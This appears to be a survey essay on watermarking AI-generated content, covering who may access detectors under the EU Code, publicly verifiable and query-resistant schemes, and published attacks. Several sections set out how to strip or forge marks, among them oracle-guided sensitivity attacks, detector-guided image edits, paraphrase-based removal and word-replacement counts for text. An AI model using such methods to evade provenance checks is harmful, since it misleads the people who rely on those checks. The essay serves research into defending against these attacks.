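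Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* describes Claude customers who cancelled their subscriptions and complained online after Anthropic announced its plans. Some feared that others would take a mark as proof that the AI had done all the work. OpenAI had raised a similar concern two years earlier, in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), which said that watermarking text could stigmatise the use of AI as a writing tool by people who are not native English speakers.

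The best reason to treat text differently from images is that people mix their own words with a model's in nearly every proportion, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show the proportion. The Media Copilot, which published Abu-Fadel's article, says that AI drafts some of its posts and human editors then revise them carefully. If the mark survived the editing, a detector would give the same answer for such a post as for an unedited draft. The Code allows providers to report what share of a text their system produced, but Li Xiang, the first author of the textGrain paper, told 樊 that the watermark can't directly measure that share. He regards the watermark as a clue for tracing a text's origin.

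With a public text detector, any customer, employer or hostile stranger could test someone's writing and post the result. Vetting prevents much of this. But it may not limit detection to people who understand the result, because the Code defines experts mainly by the kind of organisation they belong to. Providers must train their own staff, but explanatory material for users is optional, and Commitment 2 doesn't require approved users to pass a test or take a course. A school can therefore qualify even if the teacher who runs the check doesn't know that detectors can produce false positives.

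Schools and police forces can also do far more harm by misreading a result than a stranger on social media can, since a school can fail a student. To reduce that risk, a provider would have to limit access to users who have been trained and have promised not to punish anyone solely because a detector found a mark. Under those conditions, a trained freelancer would be a better candidate for access than an untrained institution.

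### Who decides, and who is left out

Under the Code, the provider decides whether an applicant is a verified expert with a legitimate need. Signatories must give access to experts who meet this description, so they can't reject a newspaper because they dislike its reporting. But Commitment 2 sets no deadline for answering an application and provides no appeal. OpenAI's case-by-case decisions may be fair, but an applicant who hears nothing for six months can find out only by complaining to a national authority, which can demand documents from the provider and inspect its detector.

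Students are in a worse position because their school is on the list and they aren't, so they can't test an essay that the school can test as often as it likes. The Code provides one partial safeguard by letting a user download a signed copy of a result, which includes the time of the check and a hash (a short code computed from the exact text). If the school shares this file, the student can confirm that the school tested the right essay and didn't invent the verdict. The student still can't test earlier drafts to find out when the mark appeared.

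Freelancers and small agencies have a similar problem with their clients. More and more contracts require writers to disclose AI use, and DesignRush, a trade publication for agencies, notes that watermarks will give these clauses technical backing. A magazine that commissions an article might qualify for Anthropic's detector as a media organisation, but the writer probably wouldn't unless Anthropic counted freelance journalists as media. DesignRush also advises agencies to treat any claim that an AI trace can be fully removed as unverified until Anthropic releases its detection tools. This is sensible, but restricting access can also leave an honest writer who has thoroughly rewritten an AI draft unable to tell a client whether the mark is still there.

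Providers could reduce these disadvantages without opening the detector to everyone. They could require any approved organisation that acts on a result to run further checks at the accused person's request, including on drafts. They could also admit students' unions and writers' associations, some of which might already count as civil society groups. Both changes would let more answers reach people trying to remove a mark, but an institution could supervise the checks and record who asked for them.

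In a study completed in January 2026, five months before the Code appeared, Puccetti proposes a more open system. A trusted authority would run a central verifier to which anyone could submit a text. The verifier would first look for signed file information and, if it found none, pass the text to each participating provider's detector. The companies whose compliance people may want to check would no longer decide who gets access, and users would not have to apply to each company separately. However, an attacker could also use the verifier to test a text against every participating provider's mark in one place.

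## The case for detectors designed to be published

Under both public and vetted access, the provider keeps a secret key and uses it to answer queries. Public-key cryptography instead uses one key to create a mark and another to check it, so the owner can publish the checking key and keep the other secret. If watermarks worked this way, anyone could run the detector on their own computer, and nobody would have to decide who should have access.

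*DHMark* (2026), a proposal for marking text, distinguishes public detection from public verifiability. Public detection means that anyone can test for the mark with public information. Public verifiability also requires that nobody can use this information to create a valid mark. A provider that posted its green-list key online would achieve public detection but not public verifiability, because a forger could use the key to fill any text with green words. An attacker could also use the key to see which words to replace to remove the mark. Most of the designs that come closest to public verifiability use marks that break easily.

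### Signed notes on files

A signed note about a file already lets anyone check the mark without being able to forge one. The leading standard for these notes comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and companies call them Content Credentials. The provider's software computes a hash of the file, includes it in the note and signs the note with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the hash and use the provider's public key to confirm that the note is genuine and belongs to that file.

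Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* is a web page that checks files for such a credential. It runs in the user's browser and the file never leaves the device, so a journalist can test a leaked picture without the company knowing. Other software that supports the standard can read the same credential, so Anthropic can't decide who checks a file or how often.

Anthropic describes the checker as reading only the credential, not the file itself. If that is literally true, the checker skips the hash comparison and would miss a genuine credential copied into another picture. A user who needs to rule that out should run a full C2PA check.

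An oracle attack on a Content Credential would be pointless, because removing the credential takes no skill. Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, point out that anyone can detach it, and that after a change of a single bit the picture no longer matches the hash in the credential. Ordinary use can also remove or invalidate a credential, such as taking a screenshot or resaving the file in a program that doesn't support the standard. C2PA has considered letting software find a lost credential through a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint of its appearance. But a watermark needs a detector, so someone would still have to decide who may use it.

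### A signature in the wording

The wording of a text can carry a signature too. Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, developed the first publicly detectable watermark for text, according to *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024). It works as follows:

1. The model writes a short opening block as usual. In the experiments, this was 16 or 32 characters long.
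2. The software hashes the block, signs the hash with the secret key and scrambles the signature so that its bits look random. The result is about 330 to 360 bits long.
3. The model writes another block, and the software hashes it down to one bit. If this differs from the first bit of the signature, the software discards the block and the model tries again. Half of all blocks give the right bit, so this takes two attempts on average.
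4. The software repeats the third step for every remaining bit.

When the next word is nearly certain, as "Rex" is after "Tyrannosaurus", trying again won't fix a wrong bit. The software can accept the error, because an error-correcting code lets the detector repair a few wrong bits later.

Anyone can check a text by trying each position as a possible start, hashing the blocks that follow, reassembling the signature and verifying it with the public key. This requires neither the model nor a secret, so readers can check a private document, such as a medical record, without showing it to the provider. False alarms practically never occur, because unmarked text has almost no chance of containing a valid signature. OpenAI's detector, by contrast, wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 100. A signature would therefore address the worry about false accusations, a large part of the case for vetting.

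The protection against forgery covers only the opening of a text. Fairoze and colleagues prove that nobody without the secret key can produce a text that tests positive unless it shares a run of characters with a genuine one. In the experiments, that run is only 16 or 32 characters long, because the signature covers only the opening block. The hash functions are public, so a forger could copy the opening block of a genuine passage, read off its signature and have another model write different text whose blocks hash to the same bits, and the detector would accept the result. A provider can choose a longer opening block, which forces the forger to copy more, but the rest of the text could still be forged. *DHMark* claims only that its own mark shows a text contains evidence authorised by the issuer, not that the issuer produced the whole document.

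Removal is much easier. One signature took up about 1,000 tokens in the most compact version and 2,000 in another. The detector needs one complete signature, and a surviving passage may begin in the middle of one, so detection is guaranteed only in an unbroken run of twice that length. Even in the compact version, that is 2,000 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. Each block's hash also depends on the earlier blocks of the same signature, so changing one word near the start scrambles nearly all the bits after it. OpenAI's detector still found 66% of marks after testers replaced a tenth of the words. A signature of this kind would hardly ever survive that much editing, and a 400-token essay is too short to hold one.

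Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can easily destroy the mark, and recommend it for long texts where this isn't a concern. It could suit a publisher who wants to let readers confirm where an AI-written report came from, but it would do little to catch a student hiding the use of AI.

### Why a tougher signature is hard to build

A signature matches only the exact data that the provider signed, whereas a useful watermark must survive compression, cropping and other common changes. Fairoze and colleagues (2025) try to combine the two by signing a description of the picture instead of its exact pixels. This description, called an embedding, is a list of numbers produced by a neural network that should stay nearly the same when the picture changes slightly. The provider signs the embedding and hides the embedding and signature in the picture with an ordinary robust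 watermark. To check a picture, anyone can extract the hidden data, verify the signature, compute a new embedding and compare it with the signed one.

The paper proves that this design works if its components work, but those available in early 2025 did not. The detector has to include the embedding network, so attackers get a copy and can calculate which tiny pixel changes will mislead the network. The researchers tested several networks on pairs of pictures, some showing the same image and some showing different ones. One of the best networks had a 98.6% chance of rating a matching pair as more similar than a non-matching one. After an attack that changed each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, this fell to 5.7%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A forger could use the same method to make an unrelated picture match a genuine signed embedding.

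Apple faced this problem in 2021, when it put a similar network on its customers' devices to detect images of child abuse. Researchers soon found ways to make different pictures produce the same result.

Space is a smaller obstacle. A compact signature needs at least 384 bits at the usual security level, and the image watermark the paper considers could hold at most 200. Fairoze and colleagues expect capacity to grow, and a provider could also store the data elsewhere and hide only a reference to it. They are less sure about the networks, although the more accurate ones resisted the attack somewhat better.

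Even a successful version would survive only accidental damage, since the researchers did not address deliberate removal. Any detector that tolerates changes has a limit beyond which it stops finding the mark. People who have a copy of the detector can search for that limit on their own computers, with no daily cap on queries and no one monitoring them. Milis and colleagues concluded in 2026 that no cryptographic design is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once, and proposed publishing one of two statistical keys instead.

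### Private detectors that withstand queries

Other researchers keep the detector's key secret but try to make its answers useless to attackers. If they succeeded, a provider could answer unlimited public queries, though it couldn't let people download the detector.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) provides the main tool. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the recipient can still read it after some bits have changed. This redundancy normally forms a visible pattern. In a pseudorandom code, the coded message looks like random bits to anyone without the key.

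Generative models need random bits anyway, so the provider can supply coded ones. Many image generators start from a block of random numbers, which they gradually turn into a picture. The code determines whether each number is positive or negative. To check a picture, the detector runs the process backwards to estimate the starting numbers and tests whether their signs fit the code.

In one version of the code, this test relies on parity checks. Each check is a secret list of a few positions, and the code arranges the bits so that the number of 1s in those positions is nearly always even. In random bits, only half of the checks come out even. If a share e of the bits is wrong and each check covers t positions, the share that comes out even is about

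(1 + (1 − 2e)^t) / 2

The table uses this formula to give the number of independent checks that would bring the average score to 4, the threshold used earlier for green lists.

| Positions per check | Wrong bits | Checks that come out even | Checks for an average score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 66% | About 150 |
| 5 | 25% | 52% | About 16,000 |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | About 1,400 |
| 10 | 25% | 50.05% | About 17 million |

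Short checks make the mark easier to detect after editing, but they are also easier for an attacker to find. In a code of 1,000 bits, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose five positions for a check, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to search, but about 260 billion trillion ways to choose ten.

Christ and Gunn's proof covers errors that don't depend on the code, but a real attacker may study many marked outputs and query the detector before choosing what to change. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues, 2024) defines security against such an attacker by comparing two situations.

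In the ideal situation, there is no key. A referee answers each request for a marked string with fresh random bits and records them. When the attacker submits a string for testing, the referee reports a mark if the string differs from a recorded one in at most a fixed share of positions, say 20%. In the real situation, the code and its key produce the strings and the answers. The code is secure if no efficient attacker can tell the two situations apart.

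This is very close to what a provider would want from a public detector. With the ideal detector, attackers learn from a verdict only whether they have changed more than 20% of a string they already have, which they could count themselves. If they can't distinguish the real detector from the ideal one, they learn nothing more from its verdicts. They can still remove the mark by changing more than 20% of the bits, but queries don't help them do it with fewer changes.

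To meet the definition, a detector must not be too tolerant. If it accepted some strings with 23% of their bits changed and rejected others, the pattern of answers could reveal something about the key. Alrabiah and colleagues solve this by hiding a random seed in the coded message. The detector recovers the seed, uses it to rebuild the original string and counts exactly how many bits differ. The message also contains an authentication tag, which stops attackers from inventing valid messages. Unlike the authentication Vaudenay recommended, this check comes after the detector has corrected the alterations, so honest edits don't make it fail.

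The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard to solve. The problem is to work out a list of secret bits from many statements about whether certain groups of them add up to an odd or even number, when some of the statements are false. The guarantee also covers only changes that replace less than a quarter of the bits, without adding or deleting any. This suits images, where the number of starting values is fixed, better than text, where deleting one word shifts everything after it.

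Length is another practical limitation for text. Alrabiah and colleagues put the randomness in typical model output at around one bit per word. A seed and a tag of 128 bits each would take at least 256 words, before the error correction that makes the mark robust. The theorems describe how the codes behave as they grow longer, but don't establish how long a text would have to be in practice. The detection key must also stay secret, because someone who has it can defeat the detector with very few changes.

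For images, counting changed bits also understates what an attacker can do. Suppose a detector tolerates wrong signs in up to a quarter of the starting numbers. Breaking it with random noise would take noise as strong as the numbers themselves. But an attacker who can estimate the numbers can change the signs of the quarter closest to zero, which takes a total change only about 9% as large. An earlier defence hid the signs by mixing all the numbers together by a secret rule.

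Lee and Chang (2026) argue in *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* that access to the detector weakens that defence. Their attacker adds many different patterns of random noise to a marked sample, submits each version and keeps the patterns that made the detector fail. Analysing these patterns statistically can reveal the mixing rule, which then helps with every later picture. Recovering the full rule for the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 would take on the order of 270 million queries, so Lee and Chang consider it impractical at that size, but they recovered enough to do significantly better than guessing.

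Lee and Chang's own design adds a new mixing rule for each picture. They prove that an efficient attacker who has queried the detector can do no better than random noise about 1.4 times as strong as the attacker's own changes. This is a strong result, but the attacker in the proof has to send all the queries in one batch, before receiving the picture they want to strip. Lee and Chang defend this choice by noting that people can spread a batch over many accounts, while a step-by-step attack has to wait for each answer. Still, someone using a public portal would usually have the picture already and could test one version after another. The proof doesn't cover that attack, which is the one providers have most reason to expect.

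### Proving a verdict without showing the key

A provider can also keep its detector private and prove that it reported the result honestly by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) cites work from 2000 to 2003 that applied these proofs to watermarks, and *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) adapts them to text from language models.

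The provider first publishes a commitment, a value that fixes the secret key without disclosing it. For the 200-word text used as an example earlier, the provider could then prove that exactly 80 words are green under the committed key. The proof covers the hash at each position, the comparison that decides whether a word is green, and the final sum. Anyone can check it and work out the score of 4.9. The method also works for SynthID-Text. But the provider has to mark its text with a hash function that suits such proofs, so it can't simply add them to text it has already marked.

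A zero-knowledge proof would help a student whose school relies on a private detector. The signed results that the EU Code provides for prove only that the provider gave an answer. A zero-knowledge proof would also show that the answer was correct for the key the provider had committed to, and a court could check it without forcing the provider to reveal that key.

The proof doesn't show that the provider marks its text with the committed key. A provider that wanted to hide its model's role could commit to a key it never uses and prove that a text doesn't match it. An auditor could catch this by generating new text with the provider's model and asking for a proof that the text carries the mark.

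Zero-knowledge proofs do not solve the problem of access. Duan and colleagues state that *PVMark* is not a publicly detectable scheme, and the provider still chooses which texts to test. The proof hides the key, but attackers can use the verdict as they would any other. In this design they also get the exact number of matches, which reveals as much as a score would. Proving only that this number exceeds the threshold would reveal less, and seems feasible because the method already proves comparisons between hidden numbers. Attackers would still learn when they had removed the mark.

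*PP-Mark* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs differently, tying each mark to the circumstances in which the model generated the content. Anyone can verify the proof without a central service, and a forger can't succeed just by adjusting content until a detector gives it a high score. But this protects only against forgery, because someone who wants to remove a mark needs verification to fail, which is much easier than getting a forged mark verified.

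### Whether any watermark can resist removal

Even perfect secrecy may not protect a watermark. In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues prove that strong watermarking is impossible under two assumptions. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without making the content significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to withstand specified changes, such as replacing a certain share of the words.

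The attacker starts with a marked answer to a prompt and replaces a few words with the help of a small, unmarked model. A judge, which can be another model, decides whether the new version answers the prompt at least as well. If it does, the attacker keeps it and makes another change. The attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or any knowledge of how the watermark works. The text doesn't have to keep its meaning either, since a student would accept a different essay that earned the same grade.

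After enough edits, the text is close to a random choice among the good answers that the edits can reach. Very few of these can carry the mark, because a detector that flagged many of them would also flag a lot of unmarked text. The proof therefore assumes that the judge is reliable and that the text loses its connection to the starting point reasonably quickly.

Zhang and colleagues tried the attack on three text watermarks using the model Llama 2 7B. The average detection score for the green-list design fell from 6.2 to 1.6. GPT-4 rated the altered texts about −0.09 compared with the originals, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means equal quality. The researchers expect the attack's assumptions to become more realistic as models improve.

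Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions on a larger scale in *Sandcastles in the Storm* and found them flawed. They edited texts in up to 1,000 steps and asked language models which of two originals each result came from. The models eventually identified the right one in all 4,555 tests, so the edited texts could still be traced to their originals. The best automatic judge scored only 77% on a measure of agreement with human ratings. The attack removed the watermark in 26% of cases on average, and in about 10% once the researchers counted only texts that human reviewers considered at least as good as the original.

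These results weaken the claim that anyone can easily remove any watermark, but they don't disprove the theorem. A text can also lose its watermark long before its origin becomes untraceable. Rewriting one sentence at a time removed one of the three watermarks in 75% of cases, although the models could always trace the edited texts. The finding about judges is probably out of date, since the best judge was a version of GPT-4o and much stronger models are now available. Harel-Canada and colleagues say that better judges could make the attack viable. The attack probably takes less computing time now too. One method, which rewrote the whole document at each step, took 213 seconds per step, or almost six hours for 100 steps.

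The theorem doesn't contradict the guarantees for pseudorandom codes, because those apply only while an attacker changes less than a fixed share of the bits, and Zhang's attacker has no such limit. The theorem also holds when nobody outside the company can query the detector, so keeping a detector private can't make its watermark strong. Keeping it private can still make the watermark harder to remove. Harel-Canada and colleagues calculated that, before the quality review, their attack would have succeeded in 36% of cases instead of 26% if the attacker had been able to see the detector's score and stop at its lowest point.

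## Images, video and audio: what a yes-or-no answer is worth to an attacker

Google's public portal reports whether a picture carries a watermark but gives no score. Attackers can still learn a lot from such yes-or-no answers, but studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest they can also do a lot without them.

### Learning a pattern from yes and no

Many early image watermarks consisted of one secret pattern, which the owner added faintly to every picture. The detector multiplied each value in a picture by the matching entry in the pattern, added up the results and compared the sum with a threshold. In the late 1990s, Ingemar Cox and Jean-Paul Linnartz described what is now called the sensitivity attack, a way to work out the pattern from the detector's answers.

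Suppose an image has only three values, 4, −2 and 4, measured from mid-grey. The secret pattern is +1, −1, +1. The detector multiplies each value by the matching number in the pattern and reports a mark if the results add up to at least 10. The attacker lowers each value by one in turn.

| Image submitted | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4, −2, 4 (original) | 10 | Yes |
| 3, −2, 4 | 9 | No |
| 4, −3, 4 | 11 | Yes |
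| 4, −2, 3 | 9 | No |

Lowering a value where the pattern has +1 lowers the sum, and the answer changes to no. Lowering a value where it has −1 raises the sum, and the answer stays yes. The last three answers therefore reveal the whole pattern, which the attacker can subtract from any other image with the same mark. Each subtraction lowers the sum by 3, the most possible without changing any value by more than 1.

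In *Watermark estimation through detector analysis* (1998), Ton Kalker, Linnartz and Marten van Dijk expected many businesses to give the public a detector as a black box, which people could query but not open. They asked whether someone could deduce the secret from it, and how much work that would take.

The simple version of the attack takes hundreds of thousands of queries on a real picture. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and testing them one by one at the Gemini app's limit of about ten images a day would take 215 years. The three-value image also started exactly at the threshold. If its values had been 14, −12 and 14, the sum would have been 40 and all three answers would have been yes, so the attacker would have learned nothing. An attacker with a strongly marked picture first has to damage it until the answer is about to change.

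But attackers can remove the mark without learning the whole pattern. They can change all the values slightly at random, note the detector's answer, and repeat with new random changes. If they add together the changes that led to a no and subtract those that led to a yes, the parts that weaken the mark build up and the rest mostly cancel out. Against this simple kind of detector, the combined change from k tests is about √k times as effective as a typical random change of the same size. After 100 tests, the attacker can remove the mark with about a tenth of the damage that random noise would do.

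Most current image detectors are neural networks, which have no single list of weights for every picture, because the effect of darkening one pixel depends on all the others. Google also trains SynthID to fit each mark to its picture, so what an attacker learns about one picture is of little use for the next. The principle still works on a single picture, though, because very close to the threshold a neural network usually behaves much like a weighted sum, and small test changes show which direction leads away from detection.

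### Attacks guided by a detector

From December 2005 to March 2006, researchers in a contest called Break Our Watermarking System tried to remove a mark of unknown design from three images, with a detector they could query. The altered images had to have a quality of at least 30 decibels, which allows a typical error of about 8 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. The entrants whose images had the highest average quality won.

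In *How we broke the BOWS watermark* (2007), the winners, Craver, Atakli and Yu, explain that they used the detector to learn how the watermark worked before they seriously tried to remove it. They looked for severe false alarms, images that the detector wrongly accepted, because these show which features it relies on. From them they identified the mathematical transform behind the mark, the range of frequencies that held it, and a flaw that made the detector sensitive to spikes of noise. Another entrant succeeded with a specialised sensitivity attack. Keeping the design secret had not protected the watermark from people who could query the detector.

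*Evading Watermark based Detection of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Zhang and Gong, 2023) applied this kind of attack to neural watermarks. The attacker sees only the detector's yes-or-no answers. The attack starts from a copy of the picture that is damaged enough to pass as unmarked, usually by heavy compression. It then moves the copy back towards the marked original in small steps, using the detector's answers to check that it still passes. Because the copy passes at the start and the attack keeps only changes that still pass, it evades the detector 100% of the time by design, so the experiment measured how much damage remained at the end.

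With 30 queries per picture, the attack changed the pictures only slightly. The table compares its changes with those made by ordinary edits strong enough to remove nearly all the marks. The measure is the largest change to any colour value in a picture, averaged over 100 pictures.

| Method | Largest change, on a scale of 0 to 255 |
|---|---|
| Attack guided by 30 answers | 8 |
| Random noise | 28 |
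| JPEG compression | 54 |
| Blur | 101 |
| Brightness and contrast | 112 |

This measure can overstate the damage done by some of the edits, since brightening a picture changes every pixel value a lot but may leave the picture usable. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures only approximate what people see. But the guided attack also did less damage than the ordinary edits on two other measures.

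They also tried an attack without queries, training their own version of the watermarking system and looking for changes that fooled it. This failed against the more sensitive detectors because their version processed images differently from the real one. So in 2023, a detector's answers made a large difference to this kind of attack. At the Gemini app's limit, 30 queries would take three days.

The experiment used only 128-by-128-pixel images and two watermarks from academic research, so the figure of 30 queries may not apply to a commercial detector. When the researchers trained the watermark to withstand attacks, the attacker needed more queries for the same quality, but still a moderate number.

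Forgers can use a detector's answers in the same way. Gong, in a 2023 talk on this work, *Evaluating the Robustness of Watermark-based Detection of AI-generated Content*, calls forging a mark "technically the same" problem as removing one. Someone could alter a genuine news photograph until a public detector reported that AI was involved, then use the result to dismiss the photograph as fake. An easier way, which requires no attack, is to upload the photograph to an AI company's own image editor and ask for a trivial change. The edited copy carries a genuine mark, so Google's portal gives the same answer as it does for a fully generated picture. For pictures, access to a detector therefore adds less to the risk of forgery than it might seem.

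Attackers have also used detectors as oracles against audio watermarks. Freedom to Tinker (2006), a technology policy blog, mentions two such analyses of watermarks in music, one of SDMI, a music-industry project to control copying, and one of MediaMax, a copy-protection system for CDs. According to the blog, watermarks work best when the owner publishes only one version of each file, keeps the mark's location secret and puts no detector in a device available to the public. Offering a detector through an online portal keeps people from taking it apart, but they can still use it as an oracle.

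Researchers have studied attacks on video and audio marks much less than attacks on image marks. But the portal gives more information about video and audio marks, because it shows which segments of a file carry the mark. One upload of a 20-segment clip can return 20 yes-or-no answers, so a daily upload limit restricts attackers less for video and audio than for images.

### How well SynthID withstands edits and attacks

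*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind marks pictures on a very large scale. One neural network adds the mark to a finished picture, and another checks for it. The researchers tested a version that Google offers to partner companies, using 10,000 photographs and 30 everyday edits, such as cropping, rotation, compression and colour filters. They set the detection threshold so that, averaged over the harshest form of each edit, about 1 in 1,000 unmarked pictures would test positive.

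| Edits to the marked photographs | Marks found by SynthID | Marks found by the runner-up, from Meta |
|---|---|---|
| All 30, at random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30, at their harshest | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Combinations of edits, at their harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% |

These results are excellent, but they cover ordinary edits, not changes an attacker has chosen to defeat the mark. They also show how a detector could help someone with no technical skill. Even at its harshest, an edit removes the mark from only 0.28% of pictures on average, so a person who tries one edit without a detector will nearly always fail. With a detector, that person can try all 30 edits on a picture and check whether any worked. By these figures, this would work for at most about 8% of pictures (30 times 0.28%), and probably far fewer, because a picture with a weak mark is likely to lose it to several of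 the edits.

Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible. For SynthID, they aim to make attacks by people who can only query the detector "computationally infeasible at scale". Removing the mark from one picture could therefore be practical even if removing it from a million would take far too much computation. Jiang and colleagues note that one fake picture of a famous person may be worth a large number of queries. Gowal and colleagues mention limiting queries as one defence, but report no success rates or query counts for deliberate attacks, so it is unclear how many answers from the portal an attacker would need.

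They are more definite that letting people download the detector would make removal particularly easy. In that case, they would worry more about forgery, which a provider can make harder by choosing carefully what information each mark carries.

Google can update its detector whenever someone finds a new attack, but it can't change the marks in pictures that people already have. Billions of marked pictures already existed when Google opened the portal to everyone. If attackers use the portal to find a weakness in how those marks work, Google can only try to compensate for it in the detector.

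### Removing marks without a detector

Attackers can remove some marks without a detector's answers. Gong's talk includes results for the mark that the image generator Stable Diffusion used in 2023, which people could erase by saving the picture as a JPEG. Newer marks survive this, but removal methods have also improved.

*Erasing the Invisible*, a 2024 contest, attracted 298 teams. According to *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"*, the five best teams in each of its two tracks removed the marks from at least 89% of the images on average while keeping the quality high. The teams had some of the feedback a detector would give, because the contest announcement, NeurIPS's *Erasing the Invisible*, promised entrants updated results during the contest. But they averaged only about nine submissions each, so they had much less feedback than an attacker who queries a detector 30 times for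 every picture.

More recent studies attacked watermarks without any feedback from a detector. In *Watermarks Attack Watermarks*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2026) reduced the share of correctly read bits by 25% to 48% without a detector or a key, although two of the eight academic schemes they tested resisted better than the rest.

*Removal Attack and Defense on AI-generated Content Latent-based Watermarking* (Lee, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can sometimes find the detector's boundary without querying it. The attack targets marks, such as those based on pseudorandom codes, that are stored in an image generator's starting numbers. It changes the signs of the numbers closest to zero.

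Moving these numbers just past zero takes the smallest change, but it distorts the bell curve that the generator relies on, which lowers the picture's quality. Reversing their signs exactly, so that 0.1 becomes −0.1, preserves the curve but moves each number about twice as far. Under some settings, this method still needed up to 15 times less distortion than random noise. The attack also outperformed random noise in tests on Stable Diffusion, where the attacker could only estimate the starting numbers. As a defence, Lee and colleagues propose the secret mixing rule, which access to a detector can weaken.

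The best comparison of removal methods is Goonatilake and Ateniese's *Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (2026). They tested five methods, each on 150 pictures marked with a pseudorandom code, and checked whether the mark was gone and whether the result stayed within a set limit of difference from the original.

| How the method works | Mark removed | Close to the original | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
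| Changes the pixels directly | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Adds noise and lets an image generator clean it up | 1 | 150 | 1 |
| Rebuilds the picture while preserving its layout | 96 | 150 | 96 |
| Estimates the starting numbers and disturbs them | 150 | 6 | 6 |
| Makes many small edits and keeps the good ones | 150 | 64 | 64 |

The last method is Zhang and colleagues' attack from *Watermarks in the Sand*, applied to images instead of text. The method that changes pixels directly needs no detector, and it removed every mark without exceeding the limit, so a detector could not have improved its success rate.

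A detector could have helped with the method that rebuilds the picture, which left the mark in 54 of the 150 cases. Without a detector, someone using this method would have to publish the picture with a 36% risk that the mark was still there. A single query would show whether it was, and after a yes the attacker could try another method and check again. This takes a handful of queries, whereas even the efficient attack by Jiang and colleagues used 30. Attackers would probably use a public detector most often to confirm a removal, since this requires no special software for choosing the queries.

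A detector's answers can also help an attacker do less damage to a picture. The researchers chose the limit in the table themselves and don't present it as a general standard for whether two pictures look alike. Someone who needs a nearly exact copy may still prefer an attack guided by those answers. But a person spreading a fake usually doesn't need such a close copy, because the public never sees the original to compare it with.

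None of these tests included SynthID, so they don't show that people can strip Google's mark without querying a detector. But they weaken the general claim that image watermarks are safe as long as the detector stays private. Google could provide much better evidence by attacking its own mark with and without access to the portal and publishing both success rates.

### Traces of removal

Someone who removes a watermark usually wants the picture to pass as an ordinary photograph, but it may not pass even after the mark is gone. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate forensic detector for each of six removal methods (the five in the table and the one by Lee and colleagues). These detectors look for signs of the removal process instead of the watermark. With a false positive rate of about 1%, each recognised at least 99% of the pictures its removal method had produced. A single detector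 trained on all six methods recognised 97.6%.

Only one of the 750 pictures in the table lost its mark, stayed close to the original and escaped the forensic detector. So an attacker who gets "not detected" from Google's portal can't assume that the picture will look unaltered to others.

The researchers checked that the detectors weren't just reacting to file formats or file sizes. They also ran ordinary pictures through lighter, harmless versions of the processing used in five of the methods. The detectors wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 4% of these pictures, depending on the method. People who retouch their own photographs with AI tools might cause similar false alarms.

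False alarms limit what a platform can do with such a detector. Suppose it checks a million pictures, of which 1,000 have had a watermark removed. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 990 of these, but also about 9,990 ordinary pictures, so only 9% of the flagged pictures would have had a watermark removed. A stricter threshold helps if the pictures aren't compressed again. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector for the method that changes pixels directly recognised 98% of pictures altered that way, but only 28% after further JPEG compression, which many websites apply automatically.

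A trace of a removal tool also doesn't prove that AI made the picture, because a photographer could leave the same kind of trace by running the tool on a real photograph. If the mark is based on a pseudorandom code, no practical test on the picture alone can show whether the tool was run on a marked picture or on an unmarked one from the same source. The trace is a reason to investigate further, whereas a watermark connects the picture to a particular company's system.

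The forensic detectors were trained on many examples from the method they were looking for, so the experiments don't show how well they would recognise a new one. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that an attacker could in principle remove a mark without any trace by replacing a picture's fine detail with detail drawn from exactly the right range of natural variation. Current methods don't achieve this, but better image generators could bring them closer.

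In one test, researchers used a complete copy of a forensic detector to adjust pictures that had already lost their marks, and 99.97% of them then passed as ordinary. A newly trained detector separated the adjusted pictures from ordinary ones perfectly. A platform could therefore keep its forensic detector private and retrain it regularly, even if its watermark detector is open to everyone. Unlike a watermark detector, a forensic detector doesn't have to keep recognizing marks that a provider added years ago.

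## Text: what each level of access adds to an attack

An attacker can slightly change every pixel in a picture without anyone noticing, but each word replaced in a 200-word text risks a clumsy phrase or a changed meaning. The attacker therefore wants to replace as few words as possible, and a detector helps most if its answers show which ones to replace.

### How many words an attacker has to change

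The 200-word example text has 80 matches (green words), and the detector reports a watermark if it counts 75 or more. An attacker must eliminate six matches to remove the mark. If the detector shows which words match, the attacker can do this with six well-chosen replacements, changing 3% of the text.

An attacker who picks words blindly has to change far more of them. A randomly chosen word matches 40% of the time and its replacement 25% of the time, so each edit removes 0.15 matches on average, and losing six matches takes about 40 edits. That many blind edits will get the text past the detector only slightly more than half the time. To be 95% sure, the attacker would have to replace about 97 words, nearly half the text.

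An attacker who gets verdicts can submit the text after each edit and stop at the first negative answer, knowing that the mark is gone. This takes about 40 edits on average. Used this way, verdicts don't help the attacker choose the edits.

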